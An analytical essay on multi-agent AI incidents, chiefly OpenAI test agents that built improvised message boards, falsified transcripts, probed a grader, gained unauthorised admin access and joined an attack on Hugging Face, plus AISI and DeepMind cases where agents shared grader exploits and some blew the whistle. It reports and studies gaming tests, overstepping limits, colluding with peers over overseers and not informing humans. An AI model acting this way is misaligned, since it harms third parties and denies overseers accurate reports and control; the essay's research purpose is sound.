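METR concludes that the agents reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even in a very long run. They built solvable versions of many of the impossible programs, but never got the test to use them. They also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. METR found falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler ones. The agents also shared tools and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

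METR says it would need further experiments to find out how difficult most of this was. It also can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The attempts to learn about the grader are better evidence that the group could do things a single agent couldn't. An agent stops running when it submits, so it can never see its own answer graded. Some agents arranged for a signal to reach the board after they had stopped running. Many attempts failed, and some agents set off false alarms and had to apologise. On 11 July one attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader, and a dozen or more agents seem to have contributed to it. A lone agent could not have used this information, however capable it was, because it would no longer have been running. Such attempts were risky for the agent that made them and didn't help with its own task,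 which raises the question of why any agent agreed to make one.

The group could also learn from a failure that ended an agent's run. When one agent tried to force a restart and disappeared, others noticed within minutes and warned everyone not to try it. If the agents had been isolated, many might have made the same mistake.

But the agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to get past the grader, in the period that METR studied. OpenAI concludes that this work did not improve their scores. The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can gain abilities that its members lack, but it also suggests that a group can be large and organised without its members benefiting from cooperation.

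### What the investigators could and couldn't see

The data are fairly complete. METR had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, it tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that sent them. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and a likely sender for six more. It estimates that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere.

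The interpretation of the transcripts is less certain. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR's three investigators could read only selected parts. They left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. These AI analysts made errors that people didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR worries that the analysts may have made those agents' reasoning seem too innocent and their coordination too impressive.

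GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators on purpose, perhaps because reading about agents that colluded made it more likely to do the same. METR saw no sign of this but isn't confident it would have noticed. The figures for messages and agents are probably more reliable than the anecdotes because they rest mostly on text searches, although AI agents wrote many of those searches too.

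The investigators made a mistake that shows how easy it is to see too much organisation. They first thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of some large project. They learned that it was the name of an agent only on their third visit, when they had more transcripts.

OpenAI chose the period that METR could study, 26 June to 13 July. It also removed some details to protect its intellectual property and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote directly. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, these restrictions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR couldn't question the internal model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. METR's remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source on that. OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

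### Earlier boards and other agents

The July board wasn't the first. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get. It left a note asking for the file in case another agent had it, though it didn't expect this to work. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and leave their own. By late June, agents with different tasks were using a board to help one another.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using an improvised board and decided not to stop the test. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it. Rebuilding it happened to erase the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

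OpenAI trained the internal model while boards like these existed, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. PHASEONE10841 may therefore have learned in training that looking for other agents tends to help, though it may also have worked this out for itself during the July incident.

Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues found another group in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used several sites but were most active on a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers that had been edited only 20 times in the previous ten years. They had to look up facts on the web, usually for five questions in a row. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and about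 65 seconds for a later one. They pooled their answers on the wiki, which could save them a lot of time.

The first successful post dates from 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when agents began writing to each other directly, and stopped almost completely after 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two cases were unrelated. The posts don't include the agents' private reasoning, so it is much harder to tell why the agents shared information than what they shared.

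Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. Reuters counted at least ten, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a smaller case in its own tests in late July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using agents based on seven models and giving them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond what the testers had allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and other things it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

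Most of the unsanctioned actions in this case came from another company's model, which suggests that looking for other agents isn't just a quirk of how OpenAI trained one system. The circumstances were similar, though. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI found that agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

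## Why the OpenAI agents helped one another

The OpenAI agents on the message board often answered one another's requests for help, and some risked their own tasks to get information that only other agents could use. An agent with an impossible task has an obvious reason to ask for help, but much less reason to give it. The best evidence on why these agents helped is their written reasoning.

### The reasons agents gave for joining the attack

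METR classified the agents' reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face. An AI analyst read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 8 to 9 am UTC on 11 July, and tagged every reason it found.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
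| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four. The analyst also picked one main reason for each agent. For about 60 agents it was information about the grader, and for about 30 it was solutions or other agents' records. METR thought these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, and its staff didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

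The tags don't show that 97 agents acted for themselves and 21 for others. Knowing how the grader worked would have been just as useful to every other agent on the board, so an agent could want this information for itself, for the others, or for both. The coordinator JAN183411 hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task, and added, "We have [large budget] and can help broader ecosystem." Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting to share.

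The last row also combines motives that we need to separate. An agent that returns favours may do so to get more help later, while one that wants to strengthen the collective may expect nothing back. And all these agents were deciding whether to join an attack, which is a different decision from whether to answer a stranger's question.

### How much self-interest explains

Much of what happened is consistent with each agent trying to pass its own test. PHASEONE10841 posted the first message because it was stuck. METR found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and that a small fraction stayed focused on those tasks throughout. A few agents made explicit trades. In one, an agent proposed that it and another agent watch over each other's files so that if either crashed, its work would survive, and the other agreed.

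According to OpenAI, the board gave agents strong incentives to communicate because it let them preserve notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool the computing power of separate runs. One agent considered looking into a bug for a peer. It saw that this wouldn't help its own task, but reasoned that the "collective may yield generic route if someone frees time". If it saved a peer some work, the peer might find a general way past the grader, which would help everyone. A commenter on the forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* thinks this kind of reasoning explains most of the cooperation, with agents helping others because the others might then help them.

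Agents lost little by helping one another when their own tasks were impossible. Suppose an agent can spend an hour on its own task, which raises its chance of passing by 1 percentage point, or on a shared project, which raises the chance that somebody finds a general method by 0.1 points. A self-interested agent should work on its own task and check the board for results. But if it is sure that its own task is impossible, working on that task gains it nothing, and the shared project is its best hope. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, so many agents were probably in this position.

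This also makes the lack of free-riding less surprising, because an agent gains from free-riding only if it has something better to do with its time, and many of these agents didn't. METR noticed no agents that worked only on their own tasks while urging others to do the broadly useful work, or that persuaded agents with different tasks to work on theirs. But METR's twelve systematic searches of the transcripts included one for agents that helped peers without a clear benefit to themselves and none for free-riding, so its failure to notice any is weaker evidence than a count would have been.

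Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for help that came too late for anyone to return. A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last, yet agents near the end of their budgets made some of the largest contributions. Some set up signals that would reach the board only after they had stopped running. One of them reasoned that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Other agents wrote tools for tasks that weren't theirs. One worried that it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself when so many others had tasks and deadlines.

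### Agents that risked their own tasks

The most striking cases of peer altruism are what METR calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent did something that might make it fail its task or end its run, and the others learned from the result. PHASEONE10841's successor often appointed recruiters to persuade agents with little budget left to take part.

These experiments could harm the agents that volunteered for them. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop one experiment because the volunteers had all gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. METR didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause.

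One of several volunteers that METR describes in detail was considering whether to bring down its own target program, which would almost certainly make the agent fail. A coordinating agent told it to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer decided to go ahead because it thought the grader would reject its answer anyway: "For our own, no way fix."

KAM1196A promised to run a similar experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A hesitated: "gut says don't throw away [remaining budget]. Yet continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have agreed in the end, but METR didn't establish whether it ran the experiment.

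A third agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run early would lose it the chance of passing. After other agents urged it to go ahead, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

All three agents had already seen their flags in a way they thought would disqualify them, so they expected to lose almost nothing by experimenting. They were wrong about the grader, so an experiment could turn a pass into a fail.

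Even very slight concern for others would be enough to explain their choice. Suppose an agent values another agent's chance of passing at a fraction r of its own. It puts its own chance at 0.5%, and expects an experiment to raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. If it volunteered, it would lose 0.5 points and the others would gain 300 in total, so it should volunteer if r is more than 1/600. If its own chance were 50%, it should volunteer only if r is more than 1/6.

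An agent called 49903 thought it had more to lose. It was the first to suggest that agents could signal the board after submitting their answers, and it prepared an ambitious signal for its own run. Minutes before submitting, it estimated that the signal had more than a 10% chance, perhaps more than 20%, of making the agent fail and would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases, so it deleted the signal.

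Other agents went ahead with simpler signals, although a fault could have made them fail too. One noted that it wouldn't be there to see the result but that setting up the signal would be altruistic. These agents are better evidence of peer altruism than the more dramatic volunteers, because a volunteer about to submit an answer may still hope to pass.

The agents probably gave some weight to one another's success, but in most of these cases that weight could have been small. Recruiters also looked for the agents with the least to lose, so the volunteers' choices don't show what a typical agent would have given up. Knowing how many agents turned the recruiters down would help.

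### A habit from training

Training could have produced agents that help others even when they gain nothing from it. The agents may have learned through OpenAI's official collaboration tool that working with others benefited them, and then kept doing it in a test where each was on its own.

OpenAI believes the improvised communication that training sometimes rewarded began this way. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

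Self-interest and habit are hard to tell apart as reasons for the help, because communication may have become common in training because it helped agents finish their own tasks. The difference would show only when helping was no longer useful to an agent, since an agent acting out of habit would keep helping.

Training could have taught the agents at least two habits, one of which is obedience. An agent that receives part of a larger job from a coordinator can do well by following instructions without knowing how its part contributes to the whole. It might treat a stranger's request on the message board the same way. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of the four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident, and is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

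The other possible habit is working for the group's score. Suppose four agents train together and get a joint reward of 1 point for each task that any of them solves. If one agent gives up a 10% chance of solving its own task, and this raises the chances of each of the other three by 5 percentage points, the expected reward goes up by 0.05 points, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. In ExploitGym, where each agent had its own score, an agent with this habit would lower its own score by helping the others. It is unclear from what OpenAI has published whether it gave the internal model joint rewards.

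An obedient agent would help when another agent asks or orders it to, while an agent working for the group's score would help when the group has enough to gain. The transcripts contain both patterns. After 49903 suggested the signals, several agents tried them within hours without being assigned the work. Most of the later experiments, however, went through recruiters. KAM1196A's reasoning combined the two motives, beginning with the duty to obey the collective and ending by comparing the value to many others with the value to itself.

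A habit from training is probably the best explanation for help that didn't benefit the helper, because it is the only explanation with direct evidence from before the incident. But OpenAI hasn't compared the internal model with a version that never trained on teamwork, so it can't say how much of the behaviour the training caused. AISI's tests suggest that looking for partners isn't unique to OpenAI's training, although none of the agents in those tests is known to have sacrificed its own task.

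### Copies that expect each other to think alike

Nearly all the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. Two instances in the same position may well make the same choice, so an agent that knows this has a reason to help even if it cares only about its own score. If it refuses, the others will probably refuse too, and it will be worse off than if they all helped.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models become more cooperative when they think they are facing themselves. The models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player got 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With two players, a player's payoff for a round was

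(10 − C) + 0.8 × T

where C is the player's own contribution and T is the total. Each point a player contributes costs it 1 and brings back 0.8, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if the partner is certain to make the same choice, each point brings back 1.6, and a selfish player should contribute everything. Both then get 16 points a round instead of 10.

Long and Teplica paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, to maximise its own payoff, or just to follow the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games. These are the average changes in points contributed per round when models believed they were playing themselves:

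| Model | Both told to be selfish | Both told to put collective welfare first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 | +2.6 | −2.8 |

The selfish models moved part of the way toward what the argument about copies predicts. The drop in the others' contributions is hard to reconcile with that argument, because a player that wants the best for everyone has no reason to contribute less to a pot it shares with a copy. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

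The wording of the prompts also mattered a great deal. Long and Teplica had been reminding the models every round who they were playing, and Sonnet sometimes treated this as suspicious, writing in one game of "the SEVENTH reminder". When the researchers reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, the largest average difference fell to about 1.3 points. GPT-4o and Sonnet now mostly contributed less when told they were playing themselves.

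In a third study, four real copies of a model played together, and the conditions differed only in whether the copies knew this. With four players, each point a player contributes brings back just 0.4, or again 1.6 if all the copies choose alike. So a selfish player that accepts the argument has even more to gain from knowing that the others are copies. But among models told to be selfish, only Qwen3 contributed more when it knew, by up to 2.5 points. Sonnet and GPT-4o showed no significant change, and Llama contributed less. Among models told to put collective welfare first, Sonnet contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more and Llama up to 1.5 more.

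Telling a model that it is playing itself can clearly change its behaviour, but not reliably in the way the argument about copies implies. The four models are much older than the ones in the incident and couldn't talk to each other, so the results don't rule out that the agents on the message board reasoned this way. The agents' own words are more direct evidence against it, because in the sacrifices that METR describes, they refer to fairness, obedience and the value to others, not to what identical copies would choose. The copies also didn't all make the same choice, since some refused to take part. Being the same model probably does more to explain why the agents understood each other so easily than why they were willing to help.

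### Thinking of themselves as a swarm

Agents that had just discovered the board tended to write about "other agents". Later, some wrote about a "collective" or a "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that this language helped cause the cooperation as well as describing it. An agent that sees itself as part of a swarm might take on tasks from others, copy what they do and put the group's interests ahead of its own.

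The post bases this on *The Artificial Self*, in which Douglas and colleagues found that a language model can identify with its weights, a single running instance or a persona, among other things. What the model identifies with affects its behavior and is easy to change. Talking to someone who holds a particular view of AI identity can shift it, even if the conversation is about an unrelated topic. A message board full of posts addressed to a swarm could have a similar effect, and each agent that came to identify with the swarm would write more such posts.

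If this is right, collective language should have become more common over time, and the agents that used it most should have been the most willing to defer and make sacrifices. The post suggests checking both predictions against the full transcripts. For now, the evidence is a small number of excerpts. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the collective. One of them noticed the change: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

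But "swarm" is also just the ordinary word for a large number of agents working together. And the agents' use of "we" suggests that they distinguished themselves from the group. The volunteer with the large budget wrote that a sacrifice would help "team" but forfeit "our chance", where "our" referred to itself alone. The agent that thought of helping a peer likewise contrasted "our task" with the collective. If these agents had fully identified with the group, they would have seen no conflict between its interests and their own.

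### Doing what the others were doing

METR quotes one agent that realised attacking outside systems went beyond what its task allowed, but argued for doing it anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Imitation would explain why nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack within hours, including agents with no clear idea of what they would gain.

The security company Check Point tested peer influence in a controlled experiment, which Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The researchers put an agent on a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder, then asked it for a report that required a file from that folder. To obey the rule, the agent had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board of messages that the researchers had written in the names of ten teammates. The researchers had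 adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule roughly half the time.

Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent less likely to break it. The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody tried to persuade it, 11% when teammates insisted that the ban no longer applied, and 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It opened the folder in 17% of runs when a teammate that had helped it earlier asked it to return the favour.

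The teammates had much more influence when they first agreed to obey the rule and then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. In the main experiment, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs if no teammate changed its mind, 74% if four did, and 98% if eight did. The teammates never asked the agent to follow them. The agent broke the rule more than 400 times after seeing at least one teammate do so. It never mentioned a teammate as a reason, and in about 90% of these cases it gave no reason.

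If agents can follow their peers without writing that they are doing so, as that last result suggests, METR's table may greatly undercount peer-related reasons, and a careful reading of the transcripts wouldn't fix this. Check Point tested only one model, which it doesn't name, and sells products that guard against such behaviour. But the runs differed only in what the teammates did, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any excerpt from the incident.

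Large groups of agents can also stay in agreement. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments in which the majority had less influence on agents as groups grew, until the groups split into factions. Models that reasoned better stayed in agreement in larger groups, and the strongest did so in groups of more than a thousand.

Imitation can't explain the first instance of a behavior, such as PHASEONE10841's request for help. It also overlaps with self-interest. An agent that sees eight teammates open a forbidden folder might conclude that the rule has changed or that nobody enforces it, which would be useful even to a planner that cared only about its task. Copying a peer that breaks a rule also differs from helping a peer, so imitation explains peer altruism only if agents helped because they saw others helping. That could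 easily have happened on a board where answers were so common, but Check Point didn't test it.

### No agent told a human

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. None tried, and only three to six, fewer than one in 200, considered it.

The AI analyst identified a few reasons in these cases. Some agents decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and some saw nobody to report to. One recognised a massive breach of Hugging Face's security, asked itself whether it could notify anyone, and answered "No user." Others turned to the message board as if it were the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs posted a call for urgent containment there.

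The agents probably weren't acting out of loyalty to other AI agents over humans. A loyal agent would presumably think about telling someone and decide against it for the others' sake, but hardly any of these agents thought about telling anyone. They also rarely discussed hiding anything from people. Most of their efforts at concealment were aimed at the grader or at automated security checks that blocked them. One agent did wonder whether to keep a method off the board in case the swarm's use of it led someone to fix the flaw, though it seems to have worried mainly about losing access.

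But the agents' excuses were poor. By 10 July they had access to the internet, several Hugging Face accounts and someone else's email. They spent days looking for ways round the grader, but METR found that even those that regretted having nobody to tell didn't look for a way to tell anyone. Agents that simply wanted to help everyone would surely have sent a message to the company they were attacking. Their helpfulness was selective, and the simplest explanation is that other agents were asking for help and humans weren't. Some agents did set limits on their own. Some refused to take part, and OpenAI mentions others that took destructive action to stop agents from transferring private data.

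The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that the agents didn't see informing people as their job. It is weak evidence about whose side they were on, though that made no difference to the result for Hugging Face.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The incident can't separate the five explanations because everything varied at once. Most of the agents ran on one model, had impossible tasks and read the same board, and the ones that gave up the most often thought they had nothing to lose. A better test would give agents harmless puzzles that they can usually solve, along with a message board they are allowed to use. Another agent would then need help that takes up part of the helper's budget and lowers its chance of success by a known amount, say from 80% to 70%. Researchers could change one thing at a time:

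| What the researchers change | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can return the favour before the helper's run ends | A means to task success | Agents stop helping when nobody can |
| Whether the model has trained on teamwork | A habit from training | A version without this training helps much less |
| Whether the agent believes the others are copies of itself | Copies that think alike | Agents help supposed copies more |
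| Whether the board refers to "the swarm" or "other agents" | Identification with a collective | Agents help more on the swarm's board |
| Whether earlier posts show agents helping or working alone | Imitation | Agents help more after seeing others do it |

More than one of these could matter. Varying how much an agent must give up to help would also show how much weight it gives to others' success. If an agent lowers its own chance of success by 10 percentage points to raise another's by 20, when nobody can return the favor, it values the other's success at least half as much as its own. Researchers would need about 200 runs in each condition to reliably tell a 10% rate of helping from a 20% rate. That is feasible, since Check Point repeated its conditions hundreds of times.

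The comparison with a model that never trained on teamwork would be the most informative. It would also be the hardest to arrange, because only a developer can produce the two versions. Only OpenAI could test the internal model, but outside researchers could run the other four comparisons on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident.

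## One hundred DeepMind agents that shared a cheat and fought it

None of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts METR searched tried to tell a human about the cheating. In a group of 100 agents at Google DeepMind, 14 cheated and 24 objected. Davide Paglieri and five DeepMind colleagues described the group in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (3 September 2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates, and the cheating surprised them.

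### Partners who were also rivals

All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions. The technology site tbreak adds that each had a randomly chosen mathematical persona, and that the instructions presented the agents as peers at a scientific conference. They had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The statements ranged from simple exercises to unsolved problems.

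The researchers told the agents to collaborate and gave them a public board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system put it in the library for everyone to study. The agents could also submit bug reports and grievances, which they believed went to the organisers, but nobody was reading them during the run. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get round the grader and reject the submission "with zero credit".

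The agents were also rivals, because only the first to submit an accepted proof of a problem got credit for it. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, calls this a first-to-solve competition. Under this rule, an agent lost much more by helping in some ways than in others. It lost little when its finished proof went into the library, because it already had the credit, though rivals might learn something from the proof that helped them with the remaining problems.

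Sharing half a proof was riskier. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing a proof first if it keeps its notes private. If it posts them, the chance that somebody finishes rises to 80%, but its own chance of being first falls to 30%. Posting the notes makes sense if the agent cares more about the group finishing the proof than about getting the credit itself.

### How the cheat spread

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 of the 71 problems. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let invalid proofs through. It worked out how to use the flaw on other problems and saved the method in its memory for future runs. Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted fake proofs of all 34 remaining problems, and the grader had accepted them.

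An agent could spread the cheat just by using it. Prover-theta's fake proofs went into the library automatically, where other agents looking for good techniques found them, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes.

Agents later also shared the cheat in private messages, which is harder to explain. A cheating agent that kept the method to itself could claim all 34 problems, but it would get only 17 if it told one rival that worked equally fast. An agent seeking only credit should therefore have kept quiet. Perhaps the agents that shared the method hoped for something in return, but the simplest explanation is that the researchers had told them to collaborate and they kept doing so when it no longer benefited them.

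Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the study's breakdown of the 100 agents:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and opposed those who did |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the cheat, and 14 of them (37%) used it. The overall rate of 14% therefore understates how often agents cheated when they knew how. If the other 62 had learned of the cheat and used it at the same rate, about 23 more agents would have cheated.

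But The Next Web goes too far when it says the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely", since 24 of the 38 refused. Only a comparison with agents that weren't given the instruction could show how much difference the instruction made.

These counts come from the first run the researchers documented. The Next Web and tbreak report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But all the agents used the same model and worked on one kind of task, so the proportions could be very different with other models or tasks.

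The converts' notes show how they changed their minds. Prover-mu feared getting zero credit until it saw the grader accept other agents' fake proofs. It then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone", but gave up after they claimed problems it was working on. Prover-zeta noted an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the problems ran out.

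This was sensible for an agent that wanted credit. The only penalty in the warning was zero credit for the submission, and an honest agent also got zero if a cheating agent claimed its problem first. So even an agent that was nearly certain the threat was real had little to lose by trying the cheat. The converts started cheating because honest work had stopped earning credit, and they could see in the library that cheating still earned it.

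### Audits, complaints and a boycott

Prover-beta found the fake proofs in the library after it lost a difficult problem to another agent. It wrote to three peers, "I am appalled to inform you that we have been swindled!" It sent the organisers reports demanding that they disqualify the cheating agents, and said in its research journal that it would stop proving things until they restored the integrity of the system.

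Prover-rho tested the flaw privately and confirmed that it worked, but did not use it. It posted a warning on the public board calling the conference "a sham", then reported the bug and quit. Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Other agents told everyone not to cheat.

Several agents also suggested how to repair the grader, which mostly checked the text of a submission. They proposed adding a separate check that each proof established the original statement. Clark notes that some of these suggestions came from converts, including prover-zeta. An agent could evidently use a flaw and also tell the organisers how to fix it, so the table separates cheats from whistleblowers too sharply.

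None of this stopped the cheating. The whistleblowers couldn't remove a fake proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and the organisers didn't see the complaints until after the run. Most agents were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. Of the 100 agents, 86 never cheated, but 34 of the 71 accepted proofs in the library (48%) were fake. A developer who tested these agents one at a time might have found most of them honest and still got this result.

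### Why the whistleblowers objected

Each fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so a whistleblower may only have been protecting its own chances. Prover-beta discovered the fraud after losing a problem. Prover-phi's demand to reopen the problems would also have given every honest agent, including prover-phi, another chance at them.

But an agent that wanted only credit would have done better to cheat while there were still problems to claim. Suppose a complaint is certain to make the organisers reopen all 34 problems, and 100 equally able agents then compete for them honestly. The agent that complained would win 0.34 problems on average. If it claims one problem by cheating instead, it does better as long as it has more than a 34% chance of keeping the credit. If the organisers have only a 10% chance of acting on the complaint, that threshold falls to 3.4%.

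Once no problems are left, an agent gives up nothing by refusing to cheat, and it can gain only by complaining. Prover-rho said in its public post that all the problems had already been solved, so it may have lost nothing by refusing. The strongest evidence of a motive other than credit would come from whistleblowers that knew how to cheat while problems were still available. Sorting the 24 whistleblowers by when they learned of the cheat would show how many did.

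The ban on cheating easily explains the refusals, but Kumari stresses that the researchers didn't tell agents to inspect one another's proofs, warn their peers or go on strike. Still, an agent could reasonably infer that organisers who forbid cheating would like to hear about it, especially if they have provided a place to send grievances. This may explain much of the contrast with the OpenAI incident, where some of the few agents that considered reporting saw nobody to report to. The OpenAI agents also had separate tasks, so they lost nothing when their peers cheated.

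A third possibility is that the whistleblowers were holding other agents to a shared norm. Words like "appalled" and "swindled" sound like moral indignation, but the indignation could have come from the role the agents were given. The researchers had cast them as mathematicians at a conference, and Gemini had presumably learned from human writing how scholars react to faked results. If the role explains the indignation, the same model cast as a team of traders might have objected much less.

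Prover-phi also suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The guess was wrong if the organisers were only studying collaboration, but it gave prover-phi another possible reason to behave well.

The instruction and the conference role together probably explain most of the opposition. Losing a problem may explain why particular agents looked closely enough to notice the fraud, but why they objected to it is a separate question. The researchers could test this by letting several agents earn credit for the same problem. Cheats would then take nothing from honest agents, so self-protection couldn't explain any whistleblowing that remained. Repeating the test without the instruction or the conference role would show how much each contributed.

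The split is some evidence against the idea that copies of one model can rely on each other to make the same choice. These agents had the same weights and core instructions, but some cheated and others went on strike over it. Differences in their personas, what they had read and whether they had lost a problem, along with some randomness, were apparently enough to make them act differently.

Agents don't always report their peers. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which models protected other models instead of flagging their failures. Critics replied that the results might reflect how the researchers set up the experiment more than the AI systems themselves. The same caution applies to DeepMind's whistleblowers, because their set-up included rivalry, an explicit ban and somewhere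 to complain.

### The case for open channels

Paglieri and colleagues, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, argue that agents without a legitimate way to communicate are likely to set up a hidden one. They therefore recommend that developers give agents channels that are attractive to use and that people can monitor and audit.

The researchers also borrow from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries. The library was also a shared resource, and the fake proofs polluted it. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, as well as ways for agents to settle disputes and help make the rules. They don't expect fixing the grader to be enough, because agents looking for the next flaw would be faster and more persistent than the people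 repairing it.

The strongest point in this argument is that the whistleblowers could see the fraud only because the fake proofs were in the library. Without the library, they would have seen only that problems were disappearing. The Next Web goes further and says that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself, but most of the other agents that cheated seem to have learned the method from the library or from messages. Without communication, far fewer agents might have cheated.

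It is also uncertain whether official channels keep agents from using hidden ones, because DeepMind had no comparison group without channels. And if the OpenAI agents' improvised communication came from training with an official tool, giving agents a channel in one setting may teach them to look for one in settings where the developer doesn't want it.

Monitoring also has to be fast. DeepMind's researchers could read everything on the board and in the library, but nobody stepped in during the run. Someone who checked once an hour could have missed the whole episode. Holding new library entries for review would have slowed honest collaboration, but it would also have stopped agents from learning the cheat there.

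Giving agents the power to punish one another has its own risks. Suppose the group could remove a proof by majority vote. If only the 38 agents that knew about the cheat voted, the whistleblowers would win 24 to 14. If removal needed 51 votes out of 100, they would have to persuade 27 of the 62 unaware agents in less than half an hour.

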